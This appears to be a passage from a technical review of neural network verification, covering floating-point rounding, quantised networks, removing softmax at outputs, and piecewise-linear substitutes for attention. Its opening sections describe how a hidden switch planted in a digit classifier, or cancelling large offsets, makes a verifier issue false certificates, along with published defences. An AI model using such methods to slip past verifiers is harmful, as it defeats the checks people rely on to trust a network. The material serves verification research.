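where ω is a huge number, such as 10¹⁷, and b is 1 for half of the possible inputs. On those inputs, the exact result is 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. A solver may add it to ω first, where rounding removes it, and get 0. The solver then misses everything that the network does when this neuron is active.

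This neuron acts as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every image of the dataset, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the switch. MIPVerify reported that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could cause 4.38% of test images to be misclassified, the same figure as for the original network, but the true figure for the modified network was 100%.

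A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but an attacker can replace it with smaller weights spread over many layers. With 20 layers, typical weights of about 6.5 are enough, and the attack on MIPVerify still worked in nearly every trial.

Murray built networks in which the error occurs in the deployed program instead. He added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost completely. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the useful signal.

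The change lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. Similar changes to two other classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Zombori and colleagues defend against this attack by adding a small random change to every weight before verification. Changing each weight by up to one part in a billion didn't affect the digit classifier's accuracy, but it stopped the two huge numbers from cancelling. In about half of cases this disables the switch permanently. In a case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of test images. Engineers should then deploy the perturbed network. This defence targets one attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

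Verifying a slightly larger input region than necessary isn't a reliable defence against rounding errors either, because, as Jia and Rinard point out, a network can multiply its own rounding errors by a large factor. Solving the MILP in exact fractions would remove the solver's errors, but the proof would then apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supported this.

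A more practical approach is to bound the rounding error and require a margin larger than the bound. For a neuron with n inputs xₖ and weights wₖ, the error in the weighted sum is at most about

n · u · Σ |wₖ·xₖ|

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. With 1,000 inputs of size up to 1 and weights of ±0.03, the bound is 0.0018. For a neuron of the same size, replacing GELU could change the weighted sum by up to 0.3 with a fine table and 5.1 with ReLU. Rounding is therefore a much smaller problem than changing the activations, unless the network amplifies it.

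Murray's own certifier bounds the rounding error over the whole input region. The table shows the share of test images both certified and correctly classified. For the last column, he tightened the bounds by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding in the network | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
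| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The penalty is small except on CIFAR-10. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the unit roundoff u is about 8,000 times larger than in 32-bit, the method certified nothing. It is also incomplete, so it doesn't replace an exact verifier. Murray says that α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum all assume real arithmetic, so their proofs need a separate allowance for rounding.

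Piecewise-linear activations make the allowance for rounding error easier to calculate. ReLU and hard-tanh only select or clip numbers, so they add no rounding error. Tanh and sigmoid do add error, and its size depends on the math library. Rounding can even change an activation's basic properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises but, in 32-bit arithmetic, falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

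Even with a piecewise-linear activation, the deployed network can differ from the verified one, depending on how the program computes the function. The formula −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) equals hard-tanh in exact arithmetic. But if z is 10⁻⁸, a program using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds z + 1 to 1 and returns 0 instead of 10⁻⁸. The verifier can use the formula, but the deployed program should clip z directly.

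### Verifying the code itself

A rounding bound has to cover every order in which the program might add numbers. That order can vary between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries designed to give reproducible results are slower and take more engineering work. Manino and colleagues point out that exchange formats such as ONNX omit many of the details needed to determine how a network will round.

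One alternative is to verify the network's C code. Eight general-purpose software verifiers were tested on 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong answer for 3%, and left the rest unsettled. Giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh hardly helped. Software verification therefore isn't yet a practical way to close the gap between the verified and deployed versions of whole networks.

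Engineers can at least compare the exported network with the program on many inputs. Somani's proofs, for example, concern circuits exported as exact fractions, and he ran separate checks against PyTorch. Such a comparison would quickly reveal a mistake like exporting a hard-sigmoid with slope 1/5 when the program uses 1/6, but it would miss a hidden switch that none of the inputs activate.

### Quantised networks and lookup tables

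Many small devices run quantised networks, which store weights and activations as integers with a fixed scale. Rounding is then part of the function the network computes, and it can be too coarse to treat as a small error.

Suppose a network computes d = 3·ReLU(x) − 1 and the property is that d stays positive for x between 0.36 and 1. In exact arithmetic, d is at least 0.08, so the property holds. If the device rounds the ReLU's output to the nearest multiple of 0.25, the output for x = 0.36 becomes 0.25 and d is −0.25, so the property fails. Rounding can also make a property hold on the device when it fails in exact arithmetic. If d is 3·ReLU(x) − 1.3 and x is between 0.4 and 1, the exact value of d at x = 0.4 is −0.1, but the device rounds 0.4 up to 0.5 and d is at least 0.2.

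*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports Giacobbe and colleagues' finding that verification results for quantised networks can differ greatly from those for the real-valued originals. A proof about a quantised network should therefore use its integer calculations.

Solvers can represent these exactly. If a device divides an integer a by 8 and rounds down to get q, the relation is

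8q ≤ a ≤ 8q + 7, with q a whole number

Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode whole quantised networks at this level of detail in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. Others use SMT solvers that reason about individual bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) explains that methods designed for real-valued ReLU networks don't carry over efficiently, because each activation becomes a staircase with many steps.

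Quantisation can also make a surrogate unnecessary. If a tanh neuron's pre-activation is an 8-bit integer, it has only 256 possible values, so a table of the corresponding outputs describes the deployed activation completely. An exact verifier can use this table with no approximation error at that neuron.

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the device can store. Jia and Rinard suggest a way to make floating-point sums independent of order too. If all weights and activations are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes any error smaller than 1/512.

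### Inputs outside the region

Bounds on pre-activations hold only for inputs in the query's input region. A ReLU that is stable inside the region can switch pieces outside it. The error limit for each unit's replacement also holds only over the range where it was proved. If a program extends the last of the 19 pieces for tanh beyond z = 3, it returns 1.09 at z = 10 instead of 1.00, an error about nine times the proved limit of 0.01.

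The code around the network can move an input outside the verified region without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers converted distances into network inputs by subtracting 1,000 metres and dividing by 500, so that a proof for distances from 500 to 1,500 metres covers inputs from −1 to 1. If the deployed code divides by 400 instead, 1,500 metres becomes 1.25, which the proof doesn't cover. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the difference between a property of the network's numbers and the real-world property people care about. It describes Vehicle, a specification language in which users state the conversion as part of the property.

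For a controller with a fixed operating range, the program can check each input against the limits and switch to a backup when an input exceeds them. This doesn't work for a typical robustness proof, which covers only a small region around one test image. A new photograph will almost never fall inside a region that engineers verified in advance, so it needs its own proof.

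## When can softmax at the output be removed exactly?

Most classifiers end with softmax, which turns K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all K classes. Softmax is not piecewise-linear. A verifier can still drop it without any approximation if the property only concerns which class wins, or if it sets a probability threshold for a network with two classes. With three or more classes, a threshold becomes a curved condition on the logits, which linear conditions can only enclose. (Softmax between layers is a different problem, because later layers use the probabilities themselves.)

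### Which class wins

The softmax probabilities share a denominator, and exp(z) increases with z, so pᵢ > pⱼ exactly when zᵢ > zⱼ. A robustness query for class i therefore consists of K − 1 linear inequalities on the logits, zᵢ − zⱼ > 0 for every other class j. Proving these inequalities also proves robustness for the classifier with softmax, with no extra margin needed.

Ratios of probabilities are just as easy, because the denominator cancels:

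pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

"Class i is at least ten times as probable as class j" means that zᵢ − zⱼ is at least ln 10, or about 2.30.

### Probability thresholds

With two classes, p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)). This is at least t exactly when

z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln(t/(1 − t))

For a threshold of 90%, the first logit has to lead by at least ln 9, about 2.20. This number has infinitely many decimals, so an engineer proving that the probability is always at least 90% should round it up.

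With K classes, dividing the softmax formula through by exp(zᵢ) shows that pᵢ ≥ t exactly when

Σ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ) ≤ (1 − t)/t

where the sum now runs over the other classes. The left side is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so it is convex, and the logits that satisfy the condition form a convex set. The edge of that set is curved, however. Take three classes and a threshold of 90%. If the winner leads one rival by 2.5, it has to lead the other by 3.54. Raising the first lead to 3 lowers the second requirement to 2.79, and raising it to 3.5 lowers the requirement to 2.51. If the edge were straight, the two reductions would be equal.

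The curved condition has a linear necessary condition and a linear sufficient condition. Each exponential in the sum is positive, so none can exceed (1 − t)/t, which means every lead must be at least ln(t/(1 − t)). The sum is small enough if each of the K − 1 exponentials is at most an equal share of (1 − t)/t, which happens when every lead is at least ln((K − 1)t/(1 − t)).

| Classes | Lead necessary for 90% | Lead sufficient for 90% |
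|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 9.10 |

The two conditions are always ln(K − 1) apart, whatever the threshold.

Suppose the property is that a ten-class network gives class i a probability of at least 90% throughout the input region, and an exact solver finds the smallest lead of class i's logit over any other logit in that region. If this lead is at least 4.39, the property holds. If it is below 2.20, the input where it occurs is a counterexample. Between these values, the result is inconclusive. For example, when the smallest lead is 3, the probability is 69% if all nine leads are 3, but 95% if the other eight are 10. Computing softmax at that input settles the question only if the probability there is below 90%, because the probability could be lower at another input.

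Further linear conditions narrow the undecided range. For example, the average lead must be at least 4.39, because the average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average exponent. If the solver finds an input where the average lead is lower, the property is false, even if every lead is above 2.20. A sufficient condition doesn't have to give the nine rivals equal shares. A lead of 2.89 over one rival is enough if the lead over each of the other eight is at least 4.97.

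An exact verifier could in principle avoid the enclosure by checking the corners of each linear piece, as Soltanalian did to maximise a network's output. The sum of exponentials is convex on each piece, so it is largest, and the probability lowest, at a corner. But a box with 20 inputs has about a million corners even before the network divides it into pieces.

### Properties that need the probabilities

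Some systems act on a prediction only if its confidence, the largest of the probabilities, is high enough, and pass the rest to a person. Others need a cap on confidence. For example, a handwritten-digit classifier should not assign 95% probability to the digit 7 when given a photograph of a shoe. The conditions above also cover caps. If the average lead of the winning class stays below 4.39 in a ten-class network, its confidence stays below 90%.

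Expected cost also depends on the probabilities. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, point out that a self-driving car's vision system may mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They give each wrong label j a cost dⱼ and require the expected cost to stay below a limit ε. Multiplying by the softmax denominator leaves

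Σ exp(zⱼ)·(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0

Suppose the image shows a cat, "dog" costs 1, "car" costs 10 and the limit is 0.5. The condition becomes

exp(z_dog − z_cat) + 19·exp(z_car − z_cat) ≤ 1

This condition has the same convex form as a probability threshold, but gives the worse mistake more weight. If the penalty for a wrong label is below the limit, its term changes sign and the condition may no longer be convex. Qin and colleagues handle both cases with a sound but incomplete method that encloses each exponential between its curve and a chord.

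An ensemble usually averages its members' softmax outputs, so removing softmax can change the winning class. Suppose three networks choose between classes A and B, and A's logit is 6 higher than B's in one network and 2 lower in each of the others. Averaging the logits would put A ahead by 0.67. But the networks give A probabilities of 99.8%, 11.9% and 11.9%, which average 41%, so the ensemble chooses B.

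The same problem arises for networks with random weights or dropout (switching off neurons at random), whose prediction is an average over many random draws. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) verifies such networks by bounding the expected softmax output. Berrada and colleagues tested whether a CIFAR-10 classifier with dropout would have low confidence on images that belong to none of its classes, even after small changes to those images. The usual score is the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. They proved a lower bound of 29% on this score, where earlier methods had proved 0%. The guarantee is still weak, because random guessing scores 50%.

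Calibration is harder to state as a query because it concerns averages over data, which a proof about one input region can't establish. In a calibrated classifier, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A verifier can instead bound a score that penalizes misplaced confidence on a labelled input, such as the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability of the true class. For a single network, this score is below c exactly when p is above exp(−c). For an ensemble, p is an average of several softmax outputs, so the condition can't be reduced to one on a single network's logits.

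### Convex bounds on softmax

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived bounds for such cases in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. They enclose each probability between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, the form that convex optimisation can use.

Earlier work split softmax into two steps, a sum of exponentials followed by a reciprocal, and enclosed each step between straight lines. Wei and colleagues keep the original curve wherever it already bends the right way. They also derive bounds from a different split,

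ln pᵢ = −ln Σ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ)

in which the sum includes class i itself. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a well-known convex function, called log-sum-exp. The table applies their formulas to two classes whose logits differ by at most 2 in either direction. It shows the bounds at the point where the logits are equal and the true probability is 0.5.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.119 | 0.881 |
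| Straight lines | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved, exponentials and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved, log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The straight-line upper bound is worse here than a constant one, with at least ten times the average error in some of Wei and colleagues' synthetic tests. They prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the other curved upper bound, but they prove the same for the lower bounds only when there are two classes.

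They then bounded the scores of five-network ensembles on 100 test images per dataset. The table shows the average upper bound on the worst-case negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Dataset | Change per pixel | Score without changes | Bound, straight lines | Bound, best curved pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2/256 | 0.105 | 0.265 | 0.251 |
| MNIST | 4/256 | 0.105 | 0.726 | 0.690 |
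| CIFAR-10 | 2/256 | 1.538 | 2.118 | 2.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/256 | 1.538 | 3.087 | 2.940 |

The curved bounds improve the result by only about 5%, and solving took five to eight times as long with a general-purpose solver. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image scores 2.30, so the guarantee in the last row is very weak. These experiments also relax every unstable ReLU without splitting it, so the results are sound but not exact. This may account for much of the remaining looseness. Wei and colleagues suggest placing their bounds inside a search that splits cases.

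### Robustness wherever the network is confident

Confidence also makes it possible to define robustness over a whole input space. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network's confidence on at least one of them exceeds a threshold. Without this condition, every classifier with more than one class would fail, because inputs just on either side of a class boundary get different classes. The paper applies the same idea to fairness, where the two inputs differ in an attribute such as gender or ethnicity.

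To check this, they give the exact verifier Marabou two copies of the network and a piecewise-linear softmax. The probability of class i is the sigmoid of zᵢ minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits. Log-sum-exp exceeds the largest of those logits by at most ln(K − 1), so they use the largest logit plus ln(K − 1) in its place. (The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of this logarithm.) They then replace the sigmoid with 35 linear pieces. If the sigmoid's unit error is δ, the result falls short of the winner's true probability by at most

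(K − 2)/(√(K − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

Without the 2δ term, this is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold of 90% with three classes, the verifier must prove the property at about 73%. The soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 50%, so the method can't certify any threshold with ten classes. Athavale and colleagues limit it to networks with two to five classes.

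Athavale and colleagues tested networks with up to 50 neurons. A two-class credit-risk network was robust above a confidence of 75%. For two classes, the linear condition on z₁ − z₂ would have given the same guarantee without the 35 pieces. A three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by criminal defendants, was fair with respect to ethnicity above a confidence of 99.9%. The proof took almost three hours. The verifier also found two people who differed in ethnicity and received different predictions, one of them with a real softmax confidence of 96.9%. It is therefore unknown whether the network is fair only for thresholds between 96.9% and 99.9%. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs can be empty, because a network that never reaches the threshold satisfies the property automatically.

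*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, TwoSafe, that drops the softmax surrogate. It replaces "confidence above t" with the necessary condition that every lead is at least ln(t/(1 − t)). This is safe because confidence is the premise of the property and every confident input meets the linear condition, so a proof for all inputs that meet the condition covers the confident ones. With five classes and a threshold of 90%, the condition admits inputs whose leads are all at least 2.20. The 2024 method subtracts its worst-case error from the threshold and admits leads down to about 1.65, so it has to prove agreement for more inputs and can report more spurious counterexamples.

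TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two runs directly, as differential verification does. The table compares the tools on inputs that differ by at most 0.001 in each coordinate, with a two-hour time limit.

| Network | ReLUs | Classes | Threshold | 2024 method | TwoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 7 | 2 | 60% | proved, 2.2 s | proved, 1.3 s |
| Particle classification | 80 | 5 | 90% | spurious counterexample | proved, 0.7 s |
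| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 70% | timed out | proved, 6,742 s |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 500 | 6 | 60% | out of memory | proved, 1.4 s |

The table doesn't separate the effect of the simpler softmax condition from the effect of tracking differences, although Athavale and colleagues attribute the older method's spurious counterexamples to the coarser softmax.

They also propose a weaker property, which counts a disagreement only if both predictions are confident. If a small change turns a 95% "dog" into a 60% "cat", a system that rejects predictions below 80% would discard the "cat" prediction anyway. TwoSafe proved the weaker property for the particle network at a threshold of 80%, but had timed out on the original property.

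With three or more classes, TwoSafe can fail to settle a query however long it runs, because it splits the inputs into ever smaller parts but never refines the confidence condition. With five classes and a threshold of 90%, an input whose top logit exceeds each of the other four by 2.20 passes the condition, although its confidence is only 69%. If such an input has a neighbour in another class, TwoSafe can neither prove the property nor accept the pair as a counterexample. Requiring the average lead to be at least ln 36, or 3.58, would exclude this input and keep every condition linear.

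## What can replace softmax inside attention?

Sparsemax and ReLU attention can replace softmax inside a transformer, and both are continuous and piecewise-linear in the attention scores. Image classifiers with ReLU attention and text encoders with sparsemax have performed about as well as their softmax versions. Researchers have trained language models with up to one billion parameters using a relative of sparsemax, but the version they used is not piecewise-linear.

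An attention layer lets each token, such as a word or an image patch, collect information from the others. It computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Token j's score for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

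A verifier can drop softmax at a classifier's output because softmax preserves the ranking of the logits, which decides the class. Inside attention, the next layer uses a weighted sum of the values, which depends on the exact weights. Suppose two tokens have the values 10 and −10. The output is 4.62 with scores of 1 and 0 but 9.05 with scores of 3 and 0, even though the ranking is the same.

Replacing softmax doesn't make the whole layer piecewise-linear, because it still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values.

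### How sparsemax works

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced a function that returns the nearest point of the probability simplex to the scores. In other words, among all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1, sparsemax picks the one that minimises

Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

where zᵢ are the scores. The solution subtracts a threshold τ from every score and turns negative results into zero:

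pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

Only one value of τ makes the weights add up to 1, and a short algorithm finds it:

1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest, and call them s₁, s₂, and so on.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k·sₖ is greater than s₁ + … + sₖ.
3. Set τ = (s₁ + … + sₖ − 1)/k.

For the scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.5), which are already sorted, step 2 gives the following numbers.

| k | 1 + k·sₖ | s₁ + … + sₖ | Greater? |
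|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.1 | no |

So k = 2 and τ = (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, which gives the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0). Softmax gives (0.53, 0.35, 0.12) for the same scores, and it never gives a token a weight of exactly zero.

Sparsemax is piecewise-linear because τ is a linear function of the scores as long as the same tokens have positive weights. If only the first two do, then τ = (z₁ + z₂ − 1)/2, and

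p₁ = (z₁ − z₂ + 1)/2,  p₂ = (z₂ − z₁ + 1)/2,  p₃ = 0

These formulas hold when z₁ and z₂ differ by less than 1 and z₃ is at most τ, and both conditions are linear. Each possible set of tokens with positive weights has its own formulas and its own region, and the formulas agree where regions meet. There are seven such sets for three scores and 2ⁿ − 1 for n scores.

### Sparsemax is not close to softmax

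With two tokens, sparsemax is a hard sigmoid of the difference between their scores, with slope 1/2 between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range. Softmax is the ordinary sigmoid of the same difference, and the outputs of the two functions differ by up to 0.269.

The gap between softmax and sparsemax is much larger with many tokens. Suppose one of 1,000 tokens has a score of 1 and the rest have 0. Softmax gives the top token a weight of 0.27%, and sparsemax gives it 100%. No single rescaling of sparsemax's inputs fixes this. Multiplying them by 0.0017 makes the two functions agree in this case, but if the top score rises to 10, softmax gives that token 96% and the rescaled sparsemax gives it 2%.

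*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) states that sparsemax can serve as a piecewise-linear approximation to softmax. The approximation is reasonable for two scores but not for long inputs. It is therefore better to train or fine-tune a network with sparsemax and deploy that network than to use sparsemax as a surrogate when verifying a softmax transformer, because the gap between the two networks would usually be too large for the surrogate's proofs to transfer.

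### Encoding sparsemax for a solver

Liao and colleagues encode the algorithm with binary variables. For n scores, an n-by-n grid of these variables describes the sorting, with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Another n binary variables, constrained by big-M inequalities, indicate whether the condition in step 2 holds for each k. Their sum is the k in step 3. Since k is an unknown, dividing by it requires a quadratic constraint. With 50 tokens, the encoding needs 2,550 binary variables for each token's list of scores.

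A shorter encoding leaves out the algorithm and gives the solver only the conditions that define the answer:

pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0) for every i,  and  Σ pᵢ = 1

The solver treats τ as an unknown. This takes one ReLU per score and one linear equation, with no division, so 50 tokens need at most 50 binary variables.

A tool that accepts only ordinary ReLU networks can't solve for τ, but the network can compute it as the largest of the numbers

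(s₁ + … + sₖ − 1)/k

over all k. In the example these are 0, 0.3 and 0.033, and the largest is the correct threshold. To see why this works, subtract the number for some k from the top k scores. The results add up to exactly 1, so their positive parts add up to at least 1, which means that the number can't be above τ. ReLUs can also do the sorting, by repeatedly replacing two numbers with their maximum and minimum.

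Many of the ReLUs may be stable. The top token's weight can't exceed 1, so τ is at most 1 below the top score, and any token scoring at least 1 below the top gets zero weight. If bounds on the scores prove that a token stays that far below the top across the whole input region, its ReLU is always inactive and the solver can ignore that token's value.

Liao and colleagues also bound the weights that remain. A token's weight is smallest when its own score is as low as possible and the others are as high as possible. If each score in the example can move by 0.1, the first weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the second between 0.2 and 0.4, and the third stays at zero. In their experiments, the ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1.

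### The other candidates

The table shows the weights that several replacements give to the scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.5). L is the number of tokens.

| Replacement | Weight of token i | Weights in the example | Piecewise-linear in the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | max(zᵢ − τ, 0) | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | yes |
| ReLU attention | max(zᵢ, 0)/L | 0.33, 0.20, 0 | yes |
| Hard selection | 1 for the top score, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0 | piecewise constant, with jumps |
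| Entmax with α = 1.5 | max(zᵢ/2 − τ, 0)² | 0.64, 0.36, 0.002 | no |
| Sigmoid attention | sigmoid(zᵢ) | 0.73, 0.65, 0.38 | no |
| SimA | product of rescaled query and key | not a function of the scores alone | no |

ReLU attention is the easiest to encode. When the input length L is fixed, the factor 1/L is a constant, so each score needs only one ordinary ReLU that doesn't depend on the other scores. But the weights don't have to add up to 1, and doubling the scores doubles the output, so the output can fall outside the range of the value vectors. Sparsemax keeps each output coordinate between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate, which gives the verifier a bound without extra computation.

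Hard selection copies the value of the token with the top score. A MILP solver can represent the choice with binary variables and multiply a 0-or-1 weight by a bounded value exactly. But the output jumps when two scores tie, so no sum of ReLUs can represent it. The weights also have zero slope away from ties, so ordinary gradient descent can't train the scores.

Top-k attention, a common compromise, applies softmax to only the k highest scores, so it still contains a smooth function. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaSplash-2* that the jumps in this selection can make training unstable. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained models with top-k attention (k = 32) on synthetic tasks with sequences of 64 tokens. On sequences four times as long, top-k attention reversed 57% of them correctly, compared with 0%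 for softmax, but its accuracy on a lookup task was 6.2%, compared with softmax's 100%.

Entmax is a family of functions that includes sparsemax. Its weights are

max((α − 1)·zᵢ − τ, 0) raised to the power 1/(α − 1)

where τ again makes them add up to 1. As α approaches 1, entmax approaches softmax, and at α = 2 it is sparsemax. Other values of α give an exponent other than 1, so the weights are curved. The popular choice α = 1.5 gives squares. A solver that already handles the products in attention could accept these squares too, without approximating them by linear pieces.

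SimA (Koohpayegani and Pirsiavash) removes softmax and instead divides each coordinate of the queries and keys by the sum of that coordinate's absolute values over all tokens. If a coordinate has the values a, 1 and 1 for three tokens, with a positive, the third value becomes 1/(a + 2), which is a curved function of a. The attention weights can also be negative.

Sigmoid attention is smooth, but each weight depends on only one score. Engineers could therefore replace the sigmoid with a hard-sigmoid or a finer piecewise-linear function with a known error at each unit. They couldn't replace softmax this way, because each of its weights depends on all the scores.

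### Accuracy in image models

Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, trained small to large vision transformers on ImageNet-21k for 30 epochs, using training settings chosen for softmax. For the same amount of compute, ReLU attention approached or matched softmax's accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The results appear only as plots, so small differences are hard to read.

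Earlier attempts to replace softmax with ReLU lost accuracy, and dividing by the number of tokens, L, avoided this loss. Softmax weights add up to 1, so they average 1/L. At the start of training, the scores and their ReLUs have roughly the same size whatever the input length, so without the division the weighted sum would grow with L. Wortsman and colleagues tried dividing by different powers of L and usually got the best accuracy with a power close to 1.

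No activation was clearly best at that scaling. The candidates included the sigmoid and ReLU6, which is ReLU capped at 6 and therefore also piecewise-linear. Removing the activation reduced accuracy, so some nonlinearity seems necessary.

Their main models also normalised the queries and keys with LayerNorm, which divides by a standard deviation and so adds another operation that isn't piecewise-linear. Accuracy changed little when they removed it from small models, but they warn that this may not hold for larger ones.

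*Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) gives exact ImageNet-1K accuracies for ReLU attention scaled by a constant. The table shows them with the SimA accuracies on the same dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Replacement | Softmax | Replacement's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, relative positions | 22 million | scaled ReLU | 80.96% | 80.93% |
| DeiT-S, absolute positions | 22 million | scaled ReLU | 80.53% | 80.03% |
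| DeiT-S | 22 million | SimA | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| CvT-13 | 20 million | SimA | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| XCiT-S12/16 | 26 million | SimA | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| XCiT-T24/16 | 12 million | SimA | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| XCiT-T12/8 | 7 million | SimA | 79.7% | 79.4% |

ReLU attention loses at most half a point here. SimA's average is the same as softmax's to within 0.1 points, but its division makes it less useful for exact verification. (The XCiT models are also unusual in that their attention compares the coordinates of the vectors instead of the tokens.)

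### Accuracy in language models

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax before transformers existed, in the attention of a recurrent network. The task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the network used attention to weight the words of the first sentence. The data came from a collection of 570,000 pairs.

| Attention | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
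|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84% | 80.99% |
| Sigmoid | 82.11% | 80.84% |
| Softmax | 82.86% | 82.08% |
| Sparsemax | 82.52% | 82.20% |

Sparsemax was slightly better than softmax on the test set and slightly worse on the development set, so the experiment shows no real difference between the two. Attention added only about one point, so any difference would be hard to detect.

The best evidence on sparsemax in transformers comes from Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *AdaSplash*. They converted two text encoders from softmax to sparsemax, RoBERTa-base (roughly 125 million parameters) and ModernBERT-base (roughly 150 million). To do this, they trained the models on another 2 billion tokens, raising α steadily from 1 to its final value over the first billion. The softmax versions they compared them with had the same amount of extra training.

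They then measured how well each model finds relevant documents in four collections. The table shows nDCG@10, a standard ranking score out of 100 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | Attention | SciFact | NFCorpus | FiQA | TREC-COVID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | softmax | 51.7 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 60.1 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa | entmax, α = 1.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 27.6 | 71.0 | 43.4 |
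| RoBERTa | sparsemax | 52.2 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 65.5 | 41.8 |
| ModernBERT | softmax | 57.7 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 67.6 | 43.4 |
| ModernBERT | entmax, α = 1.5 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 47.2 |
| ModernBERT | sparsemax | 58.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 | 71.1 | 46.0 |

Sparsemax beat softmax in seven of the eight comparisons, although much of its average gain came from TREC-COVID. Sparsemax was usually worse than entmax with α = 1.5. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that it may give zero weight to some relevant words.

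Experiments with larger entmax models have used α = 1.5. Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on 7 billion tokens. Across six short tasks, the models averaged 38.8% with entmax and 38.7% with softmax. On texts eight times as long as those used in training, the entmax model predicted the next token clearly better. Its perplexity on scientific papers was 10.1, compared with 12.7 for softmax (lower is better).

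Exact zeros are a plausible reason for this advantage. Under softmax, every extra token takes weight from the others. In the three-token example, adding a fourth token with a score of −0.5 lowers softmax's top weight from 0.53 to 0.47, while sparsemax's stays at 0.7 because the new token gets zero weight. Entmax can also give extra tokens zero weight if their scores are low enough.

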